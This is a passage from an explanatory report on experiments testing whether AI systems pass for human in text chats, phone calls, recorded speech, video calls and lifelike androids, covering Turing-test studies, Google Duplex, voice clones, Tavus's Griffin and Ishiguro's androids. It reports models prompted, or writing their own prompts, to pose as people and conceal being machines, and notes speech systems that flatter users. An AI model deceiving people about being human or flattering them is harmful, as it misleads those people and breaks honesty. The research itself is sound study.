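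With the short prompt, both models were judged human more than 30% of the time overall, but well under 50%. Prolific participants could not reliably tell either model from a person, while undergraduates could, and judged each model human less than 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt would therefore have met Turing's forecast among Prolific participants but not among undergraduates.

The figure Turing forecast for the year 2000 is low. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would have exceeded it with two more wins against Prolific participants.

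To test whether five minutes was too short, the researchers ran 396 more games with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), Llama in 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). They still could not reliably tell the human from GPT-5 or Llama. GPT-5's lead over chance was only just statistically significant.

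The extra time probably helped the judges a little. Against Prolific participants, Llama's win rate fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could have happened by chance, but they are about the same size. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4.5 had. Temtsin and colleagues observe that this could be due to the model or to the longer games, because the two models never played under the same time limit.

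### How much of the credit belongs to the prompt

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by about 37 percentage points and Llama's by 18. Because people wrote the persona, a critic can argue that the researchers deserve the credit for passing the test, since the model only followed their directions.

Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions from somebody, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Both points are sound, but Jones and Bergen accept that the models' weaker results with the short prompt, which stated exactly what they had to achieve, matter. Bergen's explanation to UC San Diego was that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

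That limitation may not have lasted long. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, prepared a Finnish test by describing it to ChatGPT 5.2 and asking it for a prompt. The model wrote a prompt for the character of a Finn aged 18 to 35 who aimed to seem ordinary, and neither clever nor helpful. The character could forget details, dodge questions, be mildly sarcastic and change its mind. It was to avoid lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly agreement, and understanding everything too quickly, all habits that give chatbots away. The researchers added only an instruction about the length of the answers. The prompt was good enough for the test that followed, although a person still had to ask for it and the model may have learnt the tricks from published accounts of earlier experiments.

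Another problem with the persona is that the human witnesses didn't have one. GPT-4.5 played a character that the researchers had picked because it did well, against people who were just being themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done equally well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but they did not test this, so the 73% win rate may owe as much to the character's appeal as to the model's skill in playing it.

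### One success in 37 games

The clearest contrary result comes from a test at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, where Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions as literally as they could. They set no time limit. Interrogators and witnesses practised with the chat software beforehand and sat in separate rooms. Nobody took part more than once, and people from the computer science and philosophy departments could not play in games that included a machine.

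They also ran the game Turing proposed as the comparison, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The men fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. GPT-4-Turbo, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, did so in 1 of 37.

The men's success rate was not statistically different from 50%, which suggests that researchers who use chance as the pass mark have not made the test much easier than Turing intended. But the sample was only 37 games, so the men's true success rate could be as low as about 41%.

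Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. Their own data give this little support. The typical game against the machine took 12 minutes, less than the 15-minute games in which GPT-5 and Llama passed. They also found no relationship between the length of a game and whether the interrogator was right, but with only one mistake in 37 games, the analysis had little chance of detecting one.

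The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. The team chose GPT-4-Turbo partly because it cost less than GPT-4. They told it to be a Canterbury student who used formal language, made frequent grammatical errors, answered in no more than two sentences and seldom asked a question back. Formal but error-filled sentences are an odd way for a student to chat, and close to the opposite of the slang that worked for GPT-4.5. In the American games, GPT-4o with the short prompt won only 17% of the time against undergraduates, so a poor result from a model of that generation is not surprising. The Christchurch interrogators also shared a university with the human witnesses and could ask about it.

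Temtsin and colleagues think their result may apply to other language models because progress has become incremental. The results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 make that doubtful, though neither model has been tested with the study's Christchurch procedure.

### A draw in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that their Finnish judges would identify the machine. Models train on far less Finnish than English, and Finns write and speak quite differently, so published text is a poor guide to how they chat. Finns also use artificial intelligence more than most Europeans. In earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

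The prediction was wrong. Of the 36 judges who completed the test, 17 picked the human at the end, 16 picked ChatGPT 5.2 and 3 were undecided.

The Finnish test was the longest of all, with games that had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but its judges asked only about five questions each on average. Each participant was judging one game while answering questions in another. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's American experiments sent a witness about four messages in a five-minute game and about eleven in a fifteen-minute one. The Finnish test is therefore a weaker answer to the complaint that Turing tests are too short than its length suggests.

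The sample was also small. Of the 33 judges who reached a decision, 17 were correct, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 69%. The test included no weak chatbot like ELIZA to confirm that the judges could spot a machine at all. The model was also given the length of the human's answer and matched it. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model, but without it judges might have identified the machine by the length of its answers alone. The test makes it less likely that using a smaller language is enough to expose a good model, but it doesn't establish that Finns can't recognise ChatGPT.

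### Friends who didn't know a machine was playing

Wellyanto and colleagues gave their system a harder task than imitating a generic human, because it had to imitate one of the researchers to people who had known him for two to thirteen years. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and let it search an archive of more than 430,000 messages from his conversations over about ten years. It also had his personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

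The system won 7 of its 20 games against the man himself. It played another 10 games in which a friend of his was also pretending to be him, and interrogators took the system for the real man in 7 of them. Neither result differs reliably from chance. People are not very good at this task even without a machine. In an earlier all-human version, interrogators picked the right friend in only 17 of 30 games.

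The games lasted ten minutes at most and had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Players could not ask the sort of personal question that would have quickly shown whether they were talking to their friend. They also did not know that a machine was playing, though 6 of the 20 said they had suspected one when the researchers raised the possibility afterwards. Because these interrogators were trying to recognise a friend and had no reason to look for signs of a machine, the experiment is better evidence about everyday impersonation than about a Turing test.

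Group conversation may be harder for the models. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 17 people and 19 language models held three-minute discussions in rooms of four, and everyone then had to say who was human. The paper reports only that people still "sometimes" confused the models with humans.

| Test | Model and its instructions | Length | Interrogators | Games in which they took the machine for the real person |
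|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, shorter games | GPT-4.5 as a shy young person using slang | Up to 5 minutes | Students and Prolific participants | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5 with the same persona | 15 minutes | Prolific participants | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo as a student writing formally | No limit, typically 12 minutes | Members of one university | 1 of 37 (3%) |
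| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with a persona it wrote itself | No limit, about 5 questions | Finnish speakers | 16 of 33 who decided (48%) |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro with one man's messages | Up to 10 minutes | His friends and colleagues | 7 of 20 (35%) |

These tests differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two of them can't show which difference caused a result. The evidence is strongest that the prompt matters, because Jones and Bergen changed it while keeping the models and the interrogators the same. Who asks the questions also matters, since Llama's results differed between undergraduates and Prolific participants. The model almost certainly matters too, although nobody has run an old one and a new one through the same three-party test with the same persona. There is less evidence that the length of the conversation matters, at least up to fifteen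 minutes, and nobody in these tests questioned a machine intensively for an hour.

### What interrogators asked, and which answers misled them

Jones and Bergen's interrogators rarely asked about poetry, chess or arithmetic, the topics Turing had imagined. They made small talk, and in half of the five-minute games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked the witness outright whether it was human in 19% of games, and tested its knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

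Interrogators gave similar reasons for choosing a witness. Jones and Bergen found that they mentioned the style of the writing, such as a typing error, in 27% of games, and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Many could say only that one witness felt right. Interrogators were more often correct when they judged how directly a witness had answered a question, or when they noticed that a witness didn't know something. One chose a witness for not knowing "something that any AI should know". This is a sensible cue when the model knows far more than most people, but it fails if the prompt tells the model to pretend not to know things.

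Asking about the weather or human experiences helped interrogators least in telling people from models. Jones and Bergen think this is because the models have read so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. People who have used ChatGPT expect machines to be patient and polite, so a rude program can seem human. That may be why ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system that was still behaving like an assistant.

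The Finnish judges made a more consistent mistake, taking colloquial Finnish as proof that a witness was human. They gave this reason in 23 of their 178 round-by-round judgements, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one exchange that Segersven and Henttonen cite as an example, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answered casually that it was fine if things went wrong and that the child shouldn't worry what others thought. The other, in tidier Finnish, recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the casual answer because it left out a comma and used a spoken form of a word.

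According to Segersven and Henttonen, language is usually the best way to catch an outsider when people play imitation games against each other, but it was the worst way to catch ChatGPT. Judges did slightly better than chance when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings, and better still when they looked for the known limits of language models, although they tried this only 24 times. Excluding the 23 judgements about colloquial language, the judges were right 64 times and wrong 55. They seem to have noticed some real differences but lost the benefit by trusting colloquial language, which no longer worked as a cue.

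Specialists may ask better questions than ordinary interrogators, who gained nothing by asking about experiences that everyone writes about. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers knew what to expect from someone who had actually climbed. This fits the narrower form of Mitchell Kapor's argument against Kurzweil, that a skilled judge could expose a machine that had never had a body.

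Wellyanto and colleagues report that friends of the witness found the system's imitation of him overdone, with too many emojis and the same "Yo bruh" three times in one chat. One friend called it incompetent and became suspicious when it let the insult pass, because the real man would have argued. Its prompt included instructions to keep to the topic, which may be why it didn't argue. The prompt also included instructions not to repeat itself, which it did anyway.

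Experience with chatbots gave interrogators no consistent advantage in the three-party games. Segersven and Henttonen think it matters more whether people's beliefs about chatbots are up to date. Most people who registered for their test used language models at least once a month.

### Whether this is the milestone that forecasters meant

Jones and Bergen write that a machine has passed the Turing test for the first time. Temtsin and colleagues call such claims premature. They disagree mostly about what the test was supposed to be, since neither side disputes the other's count of games.

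Those who accept the pass can cite Turing's forecast, which came true about a quarter of a century late in the three-party form he described. GPT-4.5 with its persona fooled ordinary interrogators more than twice as often as the 30% he predicted, in both groups of participants. The models also do well by his proposed criterion, which compares a machine with a man pretending to be a woman. Such men fooled 57% of interrogators in Christchurch, while GPT-4.5 fooled 73% and GPT-5 fooled 59% in the American games, though the people and conditions were different.

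Turing did not ask for expert judges either, and in 1952 he ruled them out. Kurzweil, Kapor and others later demanded more than he had. Anyone who accepted an ordinary five-minute test as the milestone before 2025 would need a good reason to reject it afterwards. Even the standard for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which required a program to fool half the judges in a paired conversation, now looks within reach, although the contest is no longer held and its last paired tests ran for 25 minutes rather than five.

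The case against treating these results as the forecast milestone is that Kurzweil and many others saw the test as a sign that a machine had the general intelligence of a person, which these experiments hardly examined. A witness can be judged human in a five-minute chat by seeming shy, making spelling mistakes and giving opinions on everyday matters such as lunch. By the standard of Kurzweil's 1999 book, GPT-4.5's result is one of the disputed passes he expected by 2019, and the real milestone is still to come.

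Jones and Bergen list several harder versions of the test that a model might not pass. Interrogators could have an hour or more, or be experts in psychology or artificial intelligence. Researchers could pay them for correct answers, or let them practise with feedback. In the three-party experiment, players got no feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor uses one of these harder tests, with two-hour interviews.

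Each answer is right about a different forecast. Turing's prediction about five minutes of questioning has come true, and it would be unfair to add conditions to it now. These results do not confirm forecasts that used the Turing test as shorthand for human-level intelligence, and confirming those might require a different kind of evidence.

A pass may not be permanent. Interrogators compare each witness with what they expect of people and of machines, and Jones and Bergen note that these expectations can change quickly. If Finns learn that chatbots can write colloquial Finnish, the same model could do worse in the same test a year later. People could also get used to better chatbots and find them harder to identify. Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, who once served as a human witness in such a contest and thought the test to watch would be the one a year after machines first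 passed, when people would have a chance to recover. Forecasters generally gave a single date for machines to pass for human, as if the first pass would settle the question.

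## Passing for human by voice and on video

In May 2018, five years before the first Turing tests of GPT-4, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai played a conference audience recordings of phone calls made by Google Duplex, a system that makes bookings on a user's behalf. The people who answered were staff at real businesses. According to Fortune (2019), Duplex sounded human and even said "um".

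### Google Duplex and the restaurant booking

Google made Duplex sound natural partly by limiting it to a few kinds of call. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explain that they restricted it to subjects narrow enough to explore thoroughly, and that it "cannot carry out general conversations". They trained its understanding separately for each task. Even a booking can be confusing, since "OK for 4" might mean four people or four o'clock. When Duplex detected that a call was too complicated, it signalled to a human operator to complete the task.

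Two days after the announcement, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, claimed that Duplex passed the Turing test "in the domain of making appointments", according to Synced's *Alphabet Chairman* (2018). The first Loebner contests had also restricted the subject, but their judges were trying to identify machines, whereas a receptionist trying to fill a table has little reason to wonder whether the caller is human. Google also chose which recordings to play, and Leviathan and Matias did not report how many people had mistaken Duplex for a human. Pressman (2018), who covered a press demonstration for Fortune that June, thought it was too early to give Duplex that credit.

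By March 2019 Google was releasing Duplex more widely. When a user asked for a table, Google's assistant first tried online booking services, and Duplex rang the restaurant only if that failed. In May, Google told the New York Times, in figures Gizmodo repeated, that about 25% of the calls began with a person in a call centre, and that a person stepped in during about 15% of those that began with the software. Duplex therefore completed about 64% of calls alone, and a restaurant owner who thought the caller was human would sometimes have been right. (Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) seems to apply the 15% to all calls, which would make that share 60%.)

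The newspaper also tried the service on more than a dozen restaurants, and people made three of the four successful bookings. Four bookings are too few to contradict Google's figures.

Google's later post, *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, puts the share of automated calls at 99%. That is a large improvement in completing calls without help, but it doesn't measure how often the person at the other end noticed a machine. By then Google was also using the technology to wait on hold for its users, which doesn't require passing for human.

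### What a live voice has to get right

A pause of several seconds is normal in a text chat, and Jones and Bergen slowed their programs down to make them more convincing. In spoken conversation, people typically leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns. Preparing a reply takes longer than that, so listeners must start planning one while the other person is still talking.

Most voice systems have used one program to turn speech into text, another to write a reply, and a third to read it aloud. Each stage added delay, and the system also had to decide whether a silence meant the speaker had finished or was only thinking. Duplex worked in stages too, but its engineers found ways to shorten or hide the delay. After a simple "hello?", it could use a faster, less reliable method and reply in under 100 milliseconds, usually with some hesitation in its voice. It could also say "um" while it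 prepared a harder reply. Leviathan and Matias found that a longer delay sometimes sounded more natural after a very complex sentence.

People also murmur agreement while someone else is speaking, interrupt, and stop when they are interrupted. A system that can only take turns can't do this well, so developers have begun to build full-duplex systems, which listen and speak at the same time. One of them, Griffin, from the American company Tavus, also generates video of the speaker. Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026) gives an average delay of 0.43 seconds for turning incoming audio into video, which is only one stage of the system. That is about twice the usual human gap between turns, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Griffin can start to respond before the other person has finished.

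Timing affects whether a person on a screen seems live. In *Implying social interaction and its influence on gaze behavior to the eyes*, participants explained why they thought a person on screen was live or pre-recorded. They mentioned good timing in 14 of their explanations, 13 of which were reasons for thinking the person was live.

Sound can also reveal a machine, because speech carries cues that text lacks. People stress the words that matter, let their pitch rise and fall, breathe audibly and slur some consonants, often with the noise of a room or street in the background.

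### One recorded sentence

Synthetic voices are now very good at imitating people in short recordings. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested clones of 40 real speakers, made from about four minutes of each person's speech, and 40 generated voices that copied nobody in particular. Each voice read one sentence from a standard passage. Three groups of 50 British listeners judged whether each recording was of a human.

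| Voices in the experiment | Generic AI voices judged human | Clones judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic and real | 41% | – | 81% |
| Clones and real | – | 58% | 62% |
| All three kinds | 39% | 70% | 72% |

The cloned voices matched or very nearly matched real ones. Listeners had already heard every recording at least once in an earlier rating task, so they had more than one chance to notice something wrong. In the last experiment, they could tell clones from people only very slightly better than chance.

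Listeners judged 81% of the real voices human when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but only 62% when the alternatives were clones. The same 40 real recordings were used throughout, so good imitations made people doubt real voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington and colleagues, 2025), which Lavan and colleagues cite, similarly found that listeners accepted only 67% of real voices as human when clones were among them. A machine's score in such a test therefore means little without the score for real people in the same test.

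Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every recording, and regenerated synthetic sentences that had audible faults. This made the comparison fair, but removed much of what a machine has to get right when speaking live. The experiment shows that a fraudster with a script and time to edit can produce a convincing sentence, but not that a machine could answer an unexpected question in the same voice.

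### An overheard conversation

Spoken conversation has so far been much harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, which take in speech and reply in speech. The researchers recorded 28 people talking to nine of these systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time on everyday subjects. In some conversations, the system had to play a part, such as the speaker's mother hearing about a bad exam result. By September 2025, 397 people had listened to recordings in an online game and given 2,968 verdicts on whether the second speaker was human.

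The judges rated real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They rated the systems as human between 7% and 31% of the time. The English version of Kimi-K1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest rate, just above the 30% that Turing had predicted for text. However, these judges heard less than a minute of talk and could not ask questions.

The recordings also made the test easier for the machines than a telephone call would have been. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses, which hid any slowness in a system's replies. They left out conversations in which a system disclosed that it was an AI. They also left out many human conversations with interruptions, because most systems couldn't imitate those. The machines still did badly, which slow replies can't explain.

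To find out why, Li and colleagues asked trained annotators to rate the conversations on 18 features. The systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what the speaker had said. They did worse on rhythm, stress, fillers, breath and emotion, and they were too agreeable. In a typical reply, a system called one speaker's five-day trip around Korea "absolutely amazing" and a "fantastic choice". A persona prompt might fix the flattery, as it did for GPT-4.5 in text, but it wouldn't necessarily correct the stress in a system's speech.

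To test the voice separately from the conversation, the researchers also made artificial dialogues from written scripts, some of them based on real conversations. They used cloned voices, background noise and gaps of 180 to 230 milliseconds. Listeners judged these dialogues human 26% to 38% of the time, more often than most of the live systems but much less often than real people. So even with a good script, the synthetic voices made the dialogue sound less human. That seems to conflict with Lavan's experiments, in which cloned voices did nearly as well as real ones. The most likely reason is that a conversation between friends needs much more expression than a neutral sentence about rainbows. The two teams also used different software.

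People who knew more about AI were better judges. The most familiar group was right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. In the three-party text games, however, experience gave no consistent advantage. Li and colleagues suggest that speech tests may become harder to pass as the public gets used to AI voices.

These results describe the systems of 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also come from people who overheard a conversation rather than taking part in one. No published experiment appears to have tested whether interrogators on a live telephone call can tell if they are talking to a person or a current voice system, so there is not yet a telephone win rate to compare with GPT-4.5's 73% in text.

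### Faces and video calls

A still photograph is the easiest visual test for a machine. Lavan and colleagues cite several experiments in which people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than real ones. In one experiment, participants judged only about half of the real faces to be human.

Recorded video has been harder to fake. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* tested whether people could spot deepfakes, videos that software had altered to make a politician appear to say something they hadn't. Participants correctly identified 83% of the improved fakes that used a voice actor but only 72% of those that used a synthetic voice, apparently because the synthetic voice sounded more like the politician. Guessing would have given 50%.

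More recent studies have also used recordings, so viewers couldn't ask the person on screen to turn their head or pick something up. *Is this real?* showed 1,901 undergraduates seventy ten-second clips, and the clips in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) were silent.

Tavus announced on 1 October 2026 that Griffin was the first model to pass what it called the video Turing test. Xataka's *Una compañía dice haber creado un modelo IA* gives the fullest account of the experiment. An outside platform recruited 54 people, who expected to talk to another person for one minute about what they were looking forward to that year. They rated the conversation for qualities such as naturalness and trust before Tavus asked whether they had been talking to a human. Twenty-six (48%) thought they had, compared with 1 of 41 in a similar test of the company's previous system.

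The comparison with the older system is the best part of the experiment. It shows that participants didn't answer "human" simply because they expected one, so Griffin-Lite, the version tested, must have been much more convincing. But Xataka's account mentions no group who talked to real people, so there is no human rate to compare with the 48%. With only 54 participants, the true rate for Griffin-Lite could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%.

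The participants had no reason to be suspicious either. According to Mediasat, more than half reported that they had never considered that they might not be talking to a person. Fewer people than that answered "human", so at least a few changed their minds when Tavus asked. Those who did become suspicious usually did so within 20 seconds. Someone trying to expose the machine would still have had most of the minute left. As El Imparcial's *Una nueva IA consigue engañar a 26 de 54 personas* (2026) points out, the company designed the test itself, and there is no recognised procedure for running such a test over video.

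The chip maker Nvidia also has a benchmark for this kind of conversation, in which a language model gives marks out of five. Griffin-Lite scored 3.83 for the behaviour it generated, compared with 3.92 for people, and 3.73 for perceiving the other person, compared with 4.20. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reports that the main remaining difference in the generated behaviour was Griffin-Lite's slower responses. These marks suggest that a suspicious caller would learn more by testing what Griffin-Lite can see than by studying its face.

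A stricter test would not be hard to arrange. For *Avatar Arena* (2026), Tavus recruited people online to hold two live 90-second calls, each with a different avatar, and say which seemed more human. Replacing one avatar with a real person, and telling participants that one of the two was a machine, would make this close to a three-party Turing test.

Griffin-Lite is open only to a small group of testers. Before a wider release, Tavus plans to have it tell people that they are talking to an AI. If it does, conversations with ordinary customers will not test whether it can pass for human.

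### The simulated sales assistant

Dated forecasts about voice and video are much rarer than forecasts about typed conversation. Kurzweil made two in his 1999 book. He predicted that by 2009 most routine transactions, such as purchases and reservations, would be between a person and a "virtual personality", often with an animated human face. By 2019, he expected the vast majority of transactions to involve a simulated person with a realistic appearance and two-way speech.

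Both forecasts were wrong. People stopped dealing with human sales staff for many purchases, but they mostly used web pages instead. In 2019, the year of the second forecast, Google used a talking machine for restaurant bookings only when it couldn't make them online, and the machine needed human help with more than a third of its calls. Kurzweil was too optimistic about speech technology. He also assumed that customers would want a machine to behave like a shop assistant, when a short form is a quicker way to buy a train ticket.

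His forecasts did not require the simulated person to fool anybody, so they set an easier standard than passing for human. Developers who aim for the harder standard have been less willing to give a date. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, the chief technology officer of LemonSlice, another avatar company, described its mission as making an avatar "indistinguishable from a human on a video call", but he gave no deadline, so the statement can't be scored as a forecast.

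## Androids and humanoid robots met in person

A robot met in person has to look right from every side, while an avatar on a video call is seen only from the front and usually only from the chest up. A visitor can walk round the robot, take its hand or ask it to stand up. Software can draw any movement for an avatar, but a robot needs a motor for each one and a power source.

Engineers who build androids start with the face and skin of a particular person, and their machines have usually been unable to walk. Those who build humanoid robots start with legs, arms and hands instead, and mostly leave out the skin.

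### The Total Turing Test

Stevan Harnad set out his Total Turing Test in 1991. To pass, a machine must have the whole range of human linguistic and sensorimotor abilities, according to *A truly human interface* (2015), a paper by psychologists at the London School of Economics. Sensorimotor abilities are those that involve sensing and moving, such as catching a ball or threading a needle. The psychologists thought an android that could pass was still a "distant holy grail".

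Harnad's standard, as they describe it, concerns ability more than looks, but a machine needs both to pass for human in person. Nobody would take a robot with a steel face for a person, even if it could thread a needle perfectly, and an android with perfect skin might be unable to pick the needle up.

A body also gives a machine many more ways to fail. Suppose any of six features could reveal that an android is a machine: its skin, gaze, small involuntary movements, walk, touch or warmth. If each feature has a 90% chance of fooling a visitor, independently of the others, all six will fool the visitor only 53% of the time. With twelve such features, the figure drops to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an android that is good in every respect can still fail most of the time. A longer meeting makes failure more likely, because the visitor has more chances to check each feature.

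### Two seconds behind a curtain

Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, built what Scientific American's *Android Science* called perhaps the most humanlike robots around. His first android was a copy of his four-year-old daughter. It had eight motors in its head and none in its body, so it moved unnaturally, and his daughter cried when she saw it.

For the next one he worked with Kokoro, a Tokyo company that makes mechanical dinosaurs for museums, and copied an adult, the newscaster Ayako Fujii. Repliee Q1expo had soft silicone skin five millimetres thick and 42 air-powered actuators that moved its upper body. Fujii's own make-up artist did its face. At the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi, Japan, it sat on a stool, blinked and played recorded speech. Scientific American described it as virtually indistinguishable from a woman in her thirties when seen for a few seconds from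 several metres away.

Ishiguro's team tested how much small movements help an android pass for human. A curtain opened for two seconds, and participants had to name the colour of a cloth behind it. They did not know that the android Repliee would be there too. When Repliee kept still, 70% of them realised they had seen a robot. When it made the slight movements that people make without thinking, only 30% did. Ishiguro described this result to Epstein as 70% taking the moving android for a human.

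The comparison between the still and moving android is convincing because the android was otherwise the same. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because participants were looking for a cloth, and neither account mentions a comparison with a real person behind the curtain or gives the number of participants.

In 2005 Ishiguro estimated that an android could pass as human for five to ten seconds, or perhaps ten minutes in a carefully chosen situation. He told Scientific American that a few seconds of confusion was possible "but a whole day is not". No published experiment appears to have tested the ten-minute estimate, which is twice the length of Turing's interrogation. *My Robotic Doppelgänger* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), which Ishiguro co-wrote, put the longest successful deception up to then at two seconds.

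There are reports of longer ones. Ishiguro told Epstein that some children and elderly people did not realise Repliee was a robot. His next android, Geminoid HI-1, was a copy of himself that an operator controlled and spoke through remotely. According to The Irish Times' *The rise of the robots*, visitors to his laboratory sometimes believed at first that they were meeting the professor. They had come to see him, though, so they had reason to expect him in the chair. When other researchers placed a geminoid in a public space and asked people afterwards what they had noticed, most said they had noticed a robot, even though they had not spoken to it.

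People recognize these robots as machines partly because their eyes lack a wet shine. Epstein found Repliee's eyes unsettling because they did not make the small, rapid movements of living eyes, and Ishiguro explained that the air-powered actuators were too slow. *A truly human interface* reports that a later model, Geminoid F, could look happy, sad or neutral but struggled to look angry, surprised or afraid.

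Ishiguro was more cautious about dates than most people who build such machines. In 2006 he told Epstein that there might be sophisticated androids for specialised uses "in 30 years or so", or about 2036. He doubted that an android could ever be a spouse, then allowed that it might take 100 years, and he thought robots would never be completely human. He sounded bolder in The Irish Times, where he said that it would be impossible to distinguish between people and machines in the near future. But he gave no specific date, and he was also talking about people who replace parts of their bodies.

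*Human—Android Interaction in the Near and Distant Future*, published in 2009 by a psychologist and an artificial-intelligence researcher, discussed how sophisticated androids were likely to be by about 2059, a fifty-year horizon like Turing's. It covered both psychological and engineering obstacles to making an android indistinguishable from a human. Including psychology makes sense because whether an android passes depends on what people notice.

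### A human body with a chatbot's words

When an android fails to pass, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is its body or its conversation. The London psychologists separated the two by giving a chatbot a real human body, a combination they called an echoborg.

In this method, a participant sits facing a woman and talks to her. A researcher in the next room listens, types the participant's words into a chatbot, and reads its reply into a microphone. The woman hears the reply through a hidden earpiece and immediately repeats it aloud, with suitable gestures. The psychologist Stanley Milgram used the same technique in the 1970s to speak his own words through 11- and 12-year-old children, and none of the teachers who interviewed them noticed.

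In the first experiment, the psychologists ran a three-party Turing test with Cleverbot, a program that reuses what people have typed to it. Interrogators typed questions for ten minutes. All 21 who read the answers on a screen identified the human, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two women speak the answers. Having a woman speak its answers therefore gave Cleverbot little or no help in passing as human to people who knew that one witness was a machine, although those who heard the answers rated it as more humanlike, at 4.1 out of 10 compared with 2.1 from those who read them.

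The psychologists then told other participants that they would meet either a person speaking a chatbot's words or a person pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought a person was pretending to be a chatbot, compared with 22 of the 28 who met the woman.

A further experiment did not mention machines, and participants believed they were chatting with another volunteer, but one of three chatbots supplied the words. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies said they had felt they were talking to a computer or robot. Only 3 of the 20 who met the woman said this, even though she took four to six seconds on average to answer in a sample of these conversations. But 15 of the 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and several thought the study was about shyness or disability.

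An operator speaking through a geminoid is the reverse case, because a human converses through a machine's body. According to the psychologists, people who talk to such androids don't believe they are talking to a human being. So in 2015, people who weren't suspicious could fail to notice a poor chatbot when a real person spoke its words, but an android did not pass for human even when a real person spoke through it. Language models have since become far better at conversation than Cleverbot was, so an echoborg that used one would probably seem much less odd, and the weak part of an android would be its body.

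### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but find them repulsive when they look almost human. In his graph, liking recovers once nobody can tell the robot from a person, and movement makes both the initial rise and the drop, known as the uncanny valley, larger. If the valley exists, android makers have a commercial problem as well as a technical one, because some improvements would make their products less popular.

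Bartneck and colleagues tested the idea with Ishiguro himself. Thirty-two Japanese students each sat a metre away from Ishiguro, from Geminoid HI-1, and from the same android wearing a visor with lights to make it look more like a machine. Each of the three asked the student one simple question. Half of the students saw the man and the android look about and shift naturally, while the other half saw them only blink and move their lips.

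If Mori was right, the students should have liked the android less than the man, and even less when it moved. The results supported neither prediction. Bartneck and colleagues suspected that the uncanny valley was popular partly because it gave developers an excuse when people disliked their characters or robots. They argued that the theory should no longer hold back work on realistic androids.

That goes too far for an experiment of this size. With 16 students in each movement group, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect of movement. The team used one man and his android double, and the meetings lasted about five minutes. The questionnaires also called the android "this robot", so the students knew what it was, and uncertainty about that may be part of what makes androids eerie. Evidence on the other side was also weak. Some earlier researchers, including the robot maker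 David Hanson, had relied on pictures that blended a robot into a person, and in some of these the robot's shoulders faded away.

Other findings suggest that a mismatch with expectations disturbs people more than a nearly human appearance does. Ishiguro told Epstein that his androids did not bother very young children, who perhaps had no firm idea yet of what a person should be like, but badly upset children of three or four. In the echoborg experiment that did not mention machines, participants felt less comfortable with the woman than with the screen (3.4 out of 10 compared with 5.5). Looking almost human cannot explain this, because she was human, but her appearance had led them to expect a normal conversation. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), a brain study, similarly found that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid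 robot that made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner.

A lifelike body therefore helps a machine pass for human at first, because it stops people from thinking of robots, but it also raises the standard for everything the machine does next.

### The robot that XPeng cut open

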